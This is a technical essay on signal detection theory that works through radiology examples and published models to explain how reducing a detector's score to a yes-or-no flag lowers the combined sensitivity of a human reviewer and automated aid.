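# How reducing a detector's output to a yes-or-no label limits what human and machine can detect together

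## Detection, sensitivity and the step from score to label

In many kinds of detection work, a machine and a person both examine a case before anyone acts on it. For example, a program looks for disease in a medical image that a radiologist also reads. A monitoring system tracks the instruments of an aircraft or a power plant, and when it raises an alarm, an operator checks the readings and decides whether something is wrong. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled such a pair as one detection system whose performance depends heavily on how the two interact.

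*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes an aid that answers yes or no as working in two steps. It measures the strength of the evidence for a signal, then applies a decision rule to turn that measurement into a judgment. The measurement is a *score*, the judgment is a *label*, and replacing the score with the label is *binarising*. Alerts and other binary aids are a simple and widely used form of automation (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020, *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*), and their users make decisions without seeing a score.

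A hospital might use software to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The software gives each X-ray a score, which is higher when the evidence for a collapsed lung is stronger. It shows "flag" if the score is above a fixed *threshold* and "no flag" otherwise. A radiologist then examines the X-ray with the label in view and makes the final decision. The hospital uses both because the radiologist notices some things that the score does not reflect, and the software picks up some that the radiologist misses.

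### The Gaussian detection model

The usual tool for analysing a task like this is signal detection theory. Engineers developed it in the early 1950s for detecting electronic signals in noise, and psychologists and medical researchers later adopted it. The theory divides cases into *signal cases*, which contain what the detector is looking for (here a collapsed lung), and *noise cases*, which do not. The *hit rate* is the share of signal cases that get a yes (hits), and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of noise cases that get a yes (false alarms). The rates of the other two outcomes, misses and correct rejections, add no information because they are one minus the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate.

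*Signal Detection Theory* (Landy) sets out the standard version, in which the evidence in each case is a single number. Across noise cases, that number follows a normal (Gaussian) bell curve. Across signal cases, it follows a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards higher values. Only the relative position of the curves matters, so one can set the noise average to 0 and measure everything in standard deviations. The signal average is then d' ("d prime"), the detector's *sensitivity*. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and performance is at chance, while a d' of 5 gives nearly perfect performance.

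Nobody observes the two curves directly, but a pair of rates is enough to recover d'. Suppose the software flags 84% of the films that show a collapsed lung and 16% of the films that do not. The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) about −0.99. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.99 − (−0.99) ≈ 2

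The geometry behind the formula is simple. If 16% of noise cases exceed the threshold, it lies one standard deviation above the noise average. If 84% of signal cases exceed it, it lies one standard deviation below the signal average. Add the two distances and the averages are two standard deviations apart. The same sum works from raw counts: Landy takes an observer with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials, and gets 0.784 + 0.385, a d' of about 1.17. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which is a different quantity.)

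The radiologist's own evidence also varies along a scale, though no screen displays it, and the radiologist also has to draw a line somewhere. That line is the *criterion*, the human counterpart of the machine's threshold. Where it should go depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is in signal cases than in noise cases. At any point x on the scale it equals the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve:

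likelihood ratio at x = exp(−(x − d')²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(d'x − d'²/2)

The likelihood ratio rises steadily with x, so a cut-off on the evidence and a cut-off on the ratio are the same rule. Landy shows that, to get the best average result, a decision-maker should say yes when the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against a signal, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm relative to the loss from a miss.

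Suppose that the radiologist also has a d' of 2, that one film in ten shows a collapsed lung, and that both errors are equally serious. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed 9, which puts the criterion at 2.1. In 1,000 films, the radiologist, working alone, would catch 46 of the 100 collapsed lungs and raise about 16 false alarms. With the criterion at 1, halfway between the curves, the radiologist would catch 84 and raise about 143 false alarms. The stricter criterion produces fewer errors in total, but the radiologist misses more than half of the patients who need treatment. If a miss is nine times as serious as a false alarm, this offsets the rarity of the condition, and the best criterion is back at 1.

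Raising the cut-off lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. With a d' of 2, a cut-off at 0 gives 98% hits and 50% false alarms, one at 1 gives the 84% and 16% of the example, and one at 2 gives 50% and 2%. The *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic") plots all such pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding cut-off.

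*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an example from mammography. Following up every woman whose estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5% might detect 80% of cancers and raise false alarms for 20% of healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2% might increase those rates to 95% and 50%. From these hit and false-alarm rates, the formula gives a d' of 1.68 at the 5% cut-off and 1.64 at the 2% cut-off. The two points therefore lie on almost the same curve, and choosing between them is almost entirely a matter of policy rather than diagnostic skill.

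A common summary of the ROC curve is the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen signal case scores higher than a randomly chosen noise case. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. A d' of 2 corresponds to an area of about 0.92. Real curves depart from the Gaussian shape, but usually not by much, according to Swets and colleagues.

### What remains after the threshold

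A radiologist who saw the software's score could choose any cut-off on its ROC curve, such as a lenient one for a patient on a ventilator or a stricter one for a routine check. The label fixes the cut-off, leaving one point on the curve, with 84% hits and 16% false alarms. Someone with only the label could follow it, ignore it, or mix the two at random, which adds just the straight lines from that point to the corners of the plot. The area under those lines is 0.84, compared with 0.92 for the score. Swets and colleagues criticized diagnostic programs that give only a categorical decision, often from an unexplained threshold, because different settings need different thresholds.

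The label also omits how far each film's score was from the threshold. Suppose film A scores 1.1 and film B scores 3.0. Both exceed the threshold of 1, so the radiologist sees both marked "flag". By the formula above, A's score is 1.2 times as probable in a film with a collapsed lung as in one without, which is almost no evidence of a collapse. B's score is 55 times as probable. The flag itself has a likelihood ratio of 5.3 (84% divided by 16%), and a radiologist who sees only the flag has to use that figure for both films.

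The difference matters when the radiologist's own evidence is added. Suppose half of the films show a collapsed lung, and on each of these films the radiologist sees something three times as likely in a healthy lung as in a collapsed one. If the radiologist's errors and the software's are independent, the two likelihood ratios multiply.

| What the radiologist gets from the software | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a collapsed lung, from the software alone | Chance after the radiologist's own look |
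|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 | 0.8 | 45% | 21% |
| Score 1.1 (film A) | 1.2 | 55% | 29% |
| Score 3.0 (film B) | 55 | 98% | 95% |
| "Flag", score hidden | 5.3 | 84% | 64% |
| "No flag", score hidden | 0.19 | 16% | 6% |

If the two errors are equally bad, a radiologist who sees the scores should say no to A and yes to B, while one who sees only the flags should say yes to both. The second radiologist's reasoning is sound, because 64% is the correct figure for flagged films that look like this as a group, but it is a poor estimate for either A or B.

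The first row of the table shows the opposite fault. A film that scores 0.9 offers almost the same evidence as film A, yet only one of them is flagged. Medical statisticians object to cut-points for this reason. The recommendations in *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions between treatment effect* state that it is rarely, if ever, justifiable to treat a person just below a cut-point as completely different from a person just above it.

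### Final decision, machine output, human report

The final decision usually has to be yes or no, and people often defend yes-or-no alarms on that ground. A radiologist either calls for treatment or does not, and Swets and colleagues note that someone must convert a continuous probability estimate into a choice. But where several actions are available, such as an early repeat examination, further imaging or a biopsy, a clinic can set two or three cut-offs on the same scale and match the action to the strength of the evidence.

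But the final decision can be binary even when the *machine output* is not. The radiologist can combine the software's evidence with their own and convert the result to yes or no once, at the end. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* similarly advises cancer researchers that categories are necessary for making decisions but not for analysing data, and that the loss of information is greatest when there are only two. A designer can choose to show the score itself, the label, or a *graded output* with a few levels, such as "no alarm, warning, alarm".

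Products on the market differ on this point. In November 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared BraveCX, a program that looks for collapsed lungs and for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. It shows the user either "flag" or a blank. In the maker's internal test for collapsed lungs, the program had an ROC area of 0.98, with a hit rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 3% (a d' of about 3.1). The ROC area describes a graded output that the radiologist never sees, because the worklist shows only whether the score passed one threshold.

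In January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared RevealAI-Lung, which assesses nodules that a radiologist has picked out on a lung CT scan. It shows a score from 0 to 1 beside a histogram of the scores of benign and malignant nodules in a reference database. A radiologist can estimate a likelihood ratio from this display by comparing the heights of the two bars at the nodule's score, after allowing for the sizes of the two groups. The two programs show that both formats are workable, but not which is better, because BraveCX helps to decide which films to read first and RevealAI-Lung helps to judge a nodule already under examination.

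The *human report* is a separate step in which a radiologist, whose impression comes in degrees, gives either a yes or no or a rating, depending on what a hospital or an experimenter asks for. Swets and colleagues mention a five-step scale that runs from "highly confident positive" to "highly confident negative". Landy shows that an experimenter can get four points of the observer's ROC curve from five ratings in a single session by counting only the top rating as a yes, then the top two, and so on, whereas yes-or-no answers would give one point. If the radiologist has the last word, a yes-or-no report is the final decision, and asking for a rating as well changes what a researcher can measure but not the evidence the radiologist had. But if a further rule combines the radiologist's report with the software's score, the report is an input to that rule, and reducing it to yes or no discards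 evidence just as reducing the score does.

The hospital's choice to show the radiologist "flag" instead of a score of 1.1 or 3.0 can reduce *combined sensitivity*, the d' of the radiologist and the software treated as one detector. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that even an ideal user gains less from a binary aid than from one that shows its continuous evidence. The size of that gap depends on how sensitive the user and the aid each are and where the threshold lies. How much of it people lose in practice is an empirical question, because a radiologist who makes poor use of the score may lose little when only the label is shown.

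## The best a human and a score can do together

To judge how much a label hurts detection, we need to know how well the radiologist and the software could do together with the score on display. Suppose the radiologist sees every score, knows how scores vary in films with and without a collapsed lung, and makes errors unrelated to the software's. Then the highest d' the two can reach together depends only on the d' of each.

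### Adding the evidence

Independent likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Write H for the radiologist's d' and M for the software's. Let x be the strength of the radiologist's evidence in a film and y the software's score, both in standard deviations above their noise averages. By the formula in the previous section, the radiologist's log likelihood ratio is Hx − H²/2 and the software's is My − M²/2. Together they give

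log likelihood ratio = Hx + My − (H² + M²)/2

The last term is the same for every film, so it affects only where the cut-off goes. The weighted sum Z = Hx + My varies from film to film, and each source's weight is its own d'. For film B in the earlier table, the log likelihood ratios are 4.0 for the score and −1.1 for the radiologist's impression. They add up to 2.9, a likelihood ratio of 18, which gives the 95% in the table.

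The sensitivity of Z follows in three steps. In noise films x and y both average 0, and so does Z. In signal films x averages H and y averages M, so Z averages H² + M². The variance of Z is also H² + M², because x and y each have a variance of 1, a weight multiplies the variance by its own square, and the variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the distance between the averages by the standard deviation gives

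combined d' = (H² + M²) / √(H² + M²) = √(H² + M²)

If each film is plotted with the radiologist's evidence on one axis and the score on the other, the noise films form a round cloud centred on zero. The signal films form a second cloud of the same size, centred at H on the radiologist's axis and M on the score's axis. The combined d' is the straight-line distance between the two centres, which is √(H² + M²) by Pythagoras' theorem.

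Two detectors that each have a d' of 1 can therefore reach 1.41 together. If half the films show a collapsed lung and both errors are equally bad, this raises correct decisions from 69% to 76%. A radiologist with a d' of 1 and software with a d' of 2 can reach 2.24, or 87% correct, compared with 84% for the software alone. The weaker detector adds little when the gap is wide. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) puts the gain at no more than 12% of the better source's d' when the other is half as sensitive. In the running example, the radiologist and the software both have a d' of 2, so together they can reach at most 2.83. With the cut-off midway between the averages, the pair would catch 92 of the 100 collapsed lungs in 1,000 films and raise about 71 false alarms, compared with 84 and about 143 for the radiologist alone.

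Pollack and Madans studied combined detectors in 1964, and Bartlett and McCarley credit them with two rules for yes-or-no answers: report a signal only if both detectors answer yes, or report one if either does. Neither rule uses the strength of the evidence. In *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, Sorkin and Dai (1993) adapted a problem from hearing research, in which a listener has to combine the components of a sound from several partly correlated channels, by replacing the channels with observers. They showed how an ideal group's performance depends on the number of members, the correlation between their observations and the spread of their sensitivities. They published the full analysis in 1994. The root of the summed squares is the case in which the members' errors are independent.

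Bartlett and McCarley apply the same formula to a person with an automated aid, calling it "optimal weighting". The archived manuscript of their paper misprints it without the squares, as √(H + M). For d' values of 1 and 2, that version gives 1.73, which is less than the machine achieves alone. Jones appears to make the same error in a worked example, giving 1.58 for d' values of 1 and 1.5, where the correct value is 1.80.

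### When the two differ in ability

Ideal weighting requires the radiologist to know how good each source is. A radiologist who does not know might give x and y equal weight. The sum x + y averages H + M in signal films and has a variance of 2, so the combined d' is (H + M)/√2.

| Radiologist's d' | Software's d' | Combined d', ideal weights | Combined d', equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
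| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

Equal weighting gives the best possible d' when the two are equally good, and a d' only 5% lower when one is twice as good as the other. In the last row, it does worse than the software alone, which has a d' of 3. This happens whenever the weaker one's d' is less than √2 − 1 times the stronger's, or about 41% of it. Giving the weaker one more weight is worse than weighting them equally. A radiologist with a d' of 1 who trusts their own impression twice as much as a score with a d' of 2 gets a combined d' of 1.79.

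Pairs of people seem to run into this limit. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two displays, each lasting 85 milliseconds and containing six striped patches. One patch had slightly higher contrast, and each person chose the display they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar abilities did better than their better members. In the second, the experimenters secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. On those trials the pairs no longer beat the better partner, and when one partner's sensitivity was below 40% of the other's, most pairs did worse than the better partner alone. The equal-weighting formula fitted these results, while the root of the summed squares predicted better performance than the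 pairs achieved.

In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) attribute the failure to statements of confidence that don't separate the strength of an impression from its noise. They imagine two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler overstepped the line. An umpire who is "fairly sure" may have a strong but noisy impression or a weak but precise one, and the colleague cannot tell which. In their model, stated confidence is the strength of the impression divided by its noise, and adding two such ratios amounts to equal weighting. The ideal combination needs the strength and the noise separately. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) found the same limit near 40% in pairs who could not speak and settled disagreements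 by pushing on linked handles.

Discussion may still convey something about reliability. According to *Does interaction matter?*, comparing partners' stated confidence instead of having them talk is as accurate as discussion when the partners are equally reliable, but less accurate when their reliabilities differ. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, had groups judge screens of nine gauges and found that they gave more weight to members with more reliable information. That need not contradict Bahrami and colleagues, since a group can give its more reliable members extra weight but less than their reliability warrants.

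In another experiment, Bahrami and colleagues let 14 pairs share only their choices, the equivalent of labels, and told them the correct answer after every trial so that each person could learn who was usually right. These pairs did no better than their better members. Pairs who could talk outperformed their better members, even though they never learned the correct answers. The benefit evidently came from knowing how strong the partner's evidence was on each trial, and knowing how often the partner was right overall could not replace it.

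Software has an advantage over a human partner here, because its maker can measure its d' in advance and tell the user. The software can also display a likelihood ratio instead of a raw score. The log of that ratio already includes the ideal weight, so the radiologist only has to put their own impression on the same scale and add the two.

### What the ceiling assumes

The square-root formula holds for bell curves of equal width. For other shapes, adding log likelihood ratios remains the best rule, but it requires knowing the ratio for each score. If a hospital's patients or X-ray machines differ from those in the maker's tests, a score of 3.0 may no longer favour a collapsed lung by 55 to 1. A radiologist who still uses that ratio would then give the score the wrong weight.

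The formula also requires a person who can judge in degrees and add that judgment to a number without further error, which is difficult. If the radiologist's mental arithmetic introduces random error as large as the noise already in Z, two detectors with a d' of 1 reach a combined d' of 1.00, no better than either alone. Confidence can also be misleading. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence in such cases and did worse together than alone.

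Jones points out that the ceiling depends on where noise enters. If all the noise arose after the evidence had been combined, the two d' values would add, so two values of 1 would give 2. He considers this extreme case implausible even for two cues inside one brain. It fits a radiologist and a program even less well, since each picks up its own noise before the radiologist looks at the score.

### Shared errors

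Independence is the assumption I would expect to fail most often in practice, because both partners examine the same film. A skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and it may fool the radiologist and the software alike. The relevant quantity is the correlation ρ between x and y *within* the noise films and *within* the signal films. Two good detectors will agree on most films simply because both are usually right, and that agreement does no harm. If ρ is the same in both groups of films, the ceiling becomes

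combined d'² = (H² + M² − 2ρHM) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.5 and a d' of 1 on each side, the right-hand side is 1/0.75, and the combined d' is about 1.15 instead of 1.41. More than half of the gain from having a partner has disappeared. For comparison, an ideal user who sees only the label of an *independent* machine with the same d' can still reach about 1.30. Shared errors can therefore cost more than binarising, and in this example a correlation of 0.18 already costs as much. A hospital choosing between two programs of equal d' might do better with one that shows labels but makes different mistakes from its radiologists than with one that shows scores and makes the same mistakes. (A negative correlation would raise the ceiling, since the two errors would tend to cancel.)

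Correlation reduces a weaker partner's contribution more. If the radiologist has a d' of 1, the software has a d' of 2, and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives a combined d' of exactly 2, so the radiologist adds nothing to the software. This happens whenever ρ equals the ratio of the smaller d' to the larger. At higher correlations the ceiling rises again, but only because the best weight for the weaker source becomes negative. Its evidence then mostly reflects the shared noise, which an ideal user would subtract. A radiologist is unlikely to do this, because it would mean counting their own suspicion as evidence of a healthy lung.

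A person who overlooks the correlation can weight the two sources wrongly or become overconfident. If the person's d' is 1, the software's is 2 and ρ = 0.5, using the weights for independent sources gives a combined d' of 1.89, which is lower than the software's alone. With two equally good sources, the weights are still right, but the person becomes overconfident. Multiplying the likelihood ratios might give odds of 20 to 1 when the evidence supports only about 7 to 1, so any criterion that depends on those odds will be misplaced.

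*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake for a person who estimates a quantity with the help of an AI. Overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's reduces what the AI's evidence can add, and a person who treats the two as independent also counts the shared part twice. Suppose that the person's prior knowledge, their own evidence and the AI's evidence are all equally precise. A person who assumes independence has an expected loss of 0.33 if the assumption is correct and 0.56 if the AI's evidence duplicates their own. The expected loss for a person working alone is 0.50.

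The size of the correlation has to be estimated from data. Hays built a correlation of 0.25 into the displays of some groups, and their performance fell, as the ideal-group model predicts. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) modelled what determines how well combined human and machine classifiers perform. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a model that learns the correlation between people's confidence ratings and a language model's scores.

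Jones warns that poor weighting can make a team fall short of the independent ceiling just as correlation does, so a researcher cannot safely infer ρ from the shortfall alone. He recommends comparing the two sources trial by trial, which is difficult when both are inside one observer, because one judgment may disturb the other. It is much easier with a radiologist and a program. The program can score every film while the radiologist rates the same films without seeing the scores, and a researcher can then correlate scores and ratings separately for the films with and without a collapsed lung.

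## The best a human can do with a label

A radiologist who sees the software's score can adjust their criterion for each film. If the radiologist and the software both have a d' of 1, and neither answer is favoured in advance, the ideal rule is to say yes when x + y exceeds 1. The criterion is then 0.4 for a score of 0.6 and −1 for a score of 2. A radiologist who sees only the label can do no better than use two criteria, a lenient one for flagged films and a strict one for the rest. In the running example, where both have a d' of 2, "flag" multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by 5.3 and "no flag" multiplies them by 0.19, whatever the score was.

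Robinson and Sorkin set out this strategy in a 1985 paper on computer-assisted detection and called it the *contingent criterion* model. According to Bartlett and McCarley, it has become the most common account of how people use yes-or-no aids. In 1977, Murrell had already studied people who searched for one longer line among 16, sometimes with a cue, and worked out how far apart the two criteria should be. Sorkin and Woods, also in 1985, analysed an operator and an alarm that monitor partly correlated channels.

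### Two criteria

Write h for the software's hit rate and f for its false-alarm rate. A flag has a likelihood ratio of h/f, so it divides the odds against a collapse by that amount. Let β be the likelihood ratio that a radiologist working alone requires before saying yes, which rises in proportion to those odds. The label changes the odds and nothing else, so the required ratio becomes

after a flag: β × f / h

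after no flag: β × (1 − f) / (1 − h)

Douer and Meyer (2019) reach the same result in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. They take the rule for an unaided person and replace the prior probability of a signal with its probability given an alarm, or given no alarm. The position of a required ratio on the radiologist's own scale is its natural logarithm divided by H (the radiologist's d'), measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal averages.

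In the running example, suppose again that one film in ten shows a collapsed lung and that both errors are equally bad. The required ratio of 9 (a criterion of 2.10) falls to 1.7 after a flag, which lowers the criterion to 1.26. After no flag, the radiologist needs a ratio of 48 and the criterion rises to 2.93. In 1,000 films, the results are:

| | Collapsed lungs caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 |
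|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 46 | 16 |
| Radiologist with the label | 67 | 16 |
| Radiologist with the score | 74 | 13 |

The label adds 21 detections without adding false alarms, and it provides most of the improvement that the score would bring. The gain comes almost entirely from flagged films. The software flags 143 healthy films, and the radiologist dismisses all but 15 of them. The software also misses 16 collapsed lungs, and the radiologist catches only 3 of them, because an unflagged film has to look very bad before yes is the better answer.

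Meyer and Kuchar give an example with a more lenient alarm. The human and the aid each have a d' of 1, signals and noise are equally common, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. They measure cut-offs from the midpoint between the signal and noise averages and set the aid's threshold at −0.3, which gives it a hit rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 42%. Without the aid, the required ratio β is 0.5, and the human's criterion is ln 0.5, or −0.693. An alert multiplies β by 0.42/0.79, which lowers the criterion by 0.628, from −0.693 to −1.321. The absence of an alert multiplies β by 0.58/0.21, which raises the criterion by 1.006, from −0.693 to 0.313.

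With these criteria, the human's hit rate stays at 88%, the same as without the aid, and the false-alarm rate falls from 58% to 45%. The two rates change unequally because the alarm is lenient. It sounds so often that an alert is only weak evidence of a signal, while silence is stronger evidence that there is none.

On the scale of log likelihood ratios, the distance between the two criteria depends only on h and f, a result Meyer and Kuchar credit to Murrell. The seriousness of the errors, the rarity of the condition and the skill of the reviewer move both criteria by the same amount, if at all. The distance in the example is 1.633, which becomes 1.633 divided by H on the reviewer's own evidence scale, so a reviewer with a d' of 2 should shift half as far as one with a d' of 1. The criteria coincide when the aid is useless (h equals f) and are infinitely far apart when it is perfect, in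 which case the reviewer should repeat the label.

### From two criteria to a combined d'

The radiologist now has one pair of rates for flagged films and another for unflagged films. The pair's overall rates are averages of the two, and the weights are the shares of films that get each label:

pair's hit rate = h × (radiologist's hit rate after a flag) + (1 − h) × (radiologist's hit rate after no flag)

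pair's false-alarm rate = f × (radiologist's false-alarm rate after a flag) + (1 − f) × (radiologist's false-alarm rate after no flag)

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology paper, writes the same formulas with the radiologist's rates spelled out. If c is the distance of a criterion above the midpoint, the hit rate at that criterion is Φ(H/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−H/2 − c). Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, so it reverses the function z. The pair's two rates then give the combined d' by the usual formula. (The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's paper has a slip in the false-alarm formula. The weight on unflagged cases should be one minus the *aid's* false-alarm rate.)

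Take the simplest case, in which both have a d' of 1, the software's threshold is at the midpoint, signals and noise are equally common and both errors are equally bad. The software has 69.1% hits and 30.9% false alarms, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.24, and the log of that is 0.807. The radiologist's criteria lie 0.807 below the midpoint after a flag and 0.807 above it after no flag. After a flag the radiologist says yes to 90.4% of the films with a collapsed lung and 62.1% of those without. After no flag the figures are 37.9% and 9.6%. Then

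pair's hit rate = 0.691 × 0.904 + 0.309 × 0.379 = 0.742

pair's false-alarm rate = 0.309 × 0.621 + 0.691 × 0.096 = 0.258

combined d' = z(0.742) − z(0.258) = 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30

With the score, the pair could reach a d' of 1.41. The radiologist decides correctly 69% of the time alone, 74% with the label, and 76% with the score. The label provides a little under three quarters of the possible improvement in d'.

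The missing part comes from films whose scores call for a different criterion from the fixed one the radiologist applies. A film that scores 0.6 is flagged, so the radiologist uses the lenient criterion of −0.31, measured from the noise average, although the score calls for 0.4. If their own evidence falls between those two values, they say yes when they would have said no had they known the score. Very high scores lead to the opposite mistake. A score of 2 calls for a criterion of −1, so a radiologist who knows only that the film is flagged will say no to some films that they should have said yes to.

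In the running example, where the reviewer and the detector each have a d' of 2 and the stakes are balanced, the same steps give a combined d' of 2.60, compared with 2.83 when the reviewer sees the score. In the table above, where the condition is rare and the criteria are strict, the pair's rates correspond to a d' of 2.56. The 2.60 and 2.56 differ because a reviewer with two criteria does not produce an exactly Gaussian ROC curve, so the combined d' varies slightly with where on the curve the pair operates.

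All of this assumes that the radiologist's own impression stays graded until the label has been taken into account. Suppose instead that the radiologist and the software, each with a d' of 1, both answer yes or no, using a cut-off midway between the noise and signal averages, and the hospital then combines their answers. Whether it counts a film as positive when either answer is yes or only when both are, 69% of its decisions are correct, the same as for either one alone. Stricter cut-offs for both, one standard deviation above the noise average, raise the figure for the "either" rule to 73%, still below the 74% for a radiologist who looks at the film with the label in view. Meyer and Kuchar cite a general result by Papastavrou and Athans from 1992 that, if everyone makes optimal use of what they have, giving the final decision-maker both their own measurement and the earlier detector's output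 is always at least as good as combining separate decisions at the end.

Researchers often test the model by checking whether people use a lower criterion after a yes from the aid. People do, but Bartlett and McCarley object that this is weak evidence for the model, since any strategy that makes a person tend to agree with the aid will produce such a shift. Their objection has force because a radiologist with a single criterion could produce the shift by tossing a coin to settle every disagreement with the software. In the case just worked through, this radiologist's answers would look like a criterion of −0.71 after a flag and 0.71 after no flag, close to the ideal −0.81 and 0.81. Yet the combined d' would be 1.00, so the software would have added nothing. Researchers can distinguish the two strategies by measuring sensitivity within the flagged films, which stays at 1 for someone who uses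 two criteria and falls to 0.62 for someone who tosses a coin.

### Meyer and Kuchar's maximum

Meyer and Kuchar (2020 preprint, 2021 conference paper) used these formulas to find the most that a label can contribute. For each pair of d' values, they chose a threshold for the aid, worked out the two best criteria for the human, and calculated the combined hit rate, false-alarm rate and d'. They repeated this with different thresholds until they found the highest combined d'. When the human and the aid each had a d' of 1, the maximum was about 1.30. With the human's d' still at 1, it was about 1.08 for an aid with a d' of 0.5 and about 2.06 for an aid with a d' of 2.

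They list six assumptions:

1. The operator and the organisation have the same payoffs.
2. The costs and benefits of each outcome do not depend on what the aid indicated. A radiologist who expects more blame for missing a flagged film than an unflagged one violates this.
3. Signal and noise evidence follow normal curves of equal width, and an alert does not change them.
4. Events are independent over time.
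5. Once the true state is fixed, the human's information and the aid's are uncorrelated.
6. Decisions are yes or no.

The model also assumes, though this condition is not listed, that the user is rational and knows the aid's sensitivity and threshold. Douer and Meyer state this assumption for their own version of the model. Without knowing h and f, nobody can work out where to set the two criteria.

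An alert may improve the human's evidence, contrary to the assumption that it leaves that evidence unchanged. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people seemed to have two different ROC curves, depending on whether there was an alert, perhaps because they examined a case more carefully when there was one. The effect could be large. If a flag makes the radiologist look harder, so that their d' rises from 1 to 1.5 on flagged films and stays at 1 on the others, software with a d' of 1 brings the pair to about 1.5. That is more than the 1.41 possible with a score and a constant level of attention. But a high score might prompt the same second look, so this doesn't show that a label is better than a score. And if the absence of a flag makes the radiologist careless, the pair would perform worse.

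The assumption that the human and the alarm have uncorrelated information is the one more likely to make the maximum too high, and Meyer and Kuchar say their figures are probably high for this reason. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested the effect of correlation on people who watched for abnormal states with an automated alarm while doing a tracking task. The human and the alarm monitored information that was independent, partly independent or dependent, and the whole system became less sensitive as dependence grew.

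Theory predicts this too. With a d' of 1 on each side and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best combined d' is about 1.12 with a label and 1.15 with a score. The best criteria also move closer together, from −0.31 and 1.31 when errors are independent to about −0.10 and 1.10 (measured from the noise average), because the label partly repeats what the radiologist has seen. Shared errors reduce the benefit of both formats and leave only a small absolute difference between them.

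### An approximation and its errors

Finding the maximum takes a search for each pair of d' values, so Meyer and Kuchar looked for a shortcut. They took the root of the summed squares, which is the ceiling for a score, and subtracted something for the lost information:

combined d' ≈ √(H² + M² − 0.3HM)

The best-fitting coefficient was 0.3024, which they rounded, and the formula accounted for 99.7% of the variance in their calculated values. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* quotes the formula as an approximation for when the aid's threshold is the best one for the pair.

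The formula fits combined d' closely largely because most of the variance comes from how good the two detectors are individually. It is much less accurate at predicting how much the second detector adds, which is what a designer wants to know. The table compares the formula with the exact calculation for a midpoint threshold and balanced stakes.

| Radiologist's d' | Software's d' | With the label, exact | With the label, approximation | With the score |
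|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.16 |

The first row's result is impossible because an optimal user can always ignore the label, so the combined d' cannot be lower than the radiologist's own. The approximation is lower whenever M² is less than 0.3HM, that is, whenever the software's d' is under 0.3 times the radiologist's. The shortfall is never more than about 1% of the radiologist's d', which hardly affects predictions of overall performance but matters when deciding whether a weak aid is worth having, because the formula gives a small harm where there is a small benefit. Someone who compared real users with this benchmark could also conclude that users who merely ignored the aid had outperformed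 the ideal.

The approximation also ignores which detector is better. Exchanging H and M leaves it unchanged, so it gives 2.10 in both cases, while the exact value is 2.16 when the radiologist is better and 2.06 when the software is. The difference matters because the better detector alone already reaches 2. Combining the two therefore adds 0.16 when the radiologist is better and less than 0.06 when the software is, but the approximation gives 0.10 for both. A benchmark for a reliable aid and a less reliable human should use the exact formulas, which fit easily into a spreadsheet.

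### When the software is the better detector

If the machine reports a score, a detector with a d' of 2 and one with a d' of 1 can reach 2.24 together, whichever of them is the machine. If it reports only a label, the result depends on which detector is stronger. When the radiologist is stronger, the label discards detail from the weaker source, and the pair keeps about two thirds of the gain that a score would have brought. When the software is stronger, the label discards detail from the better source, and the pair keeps less than a quarter of that gain.

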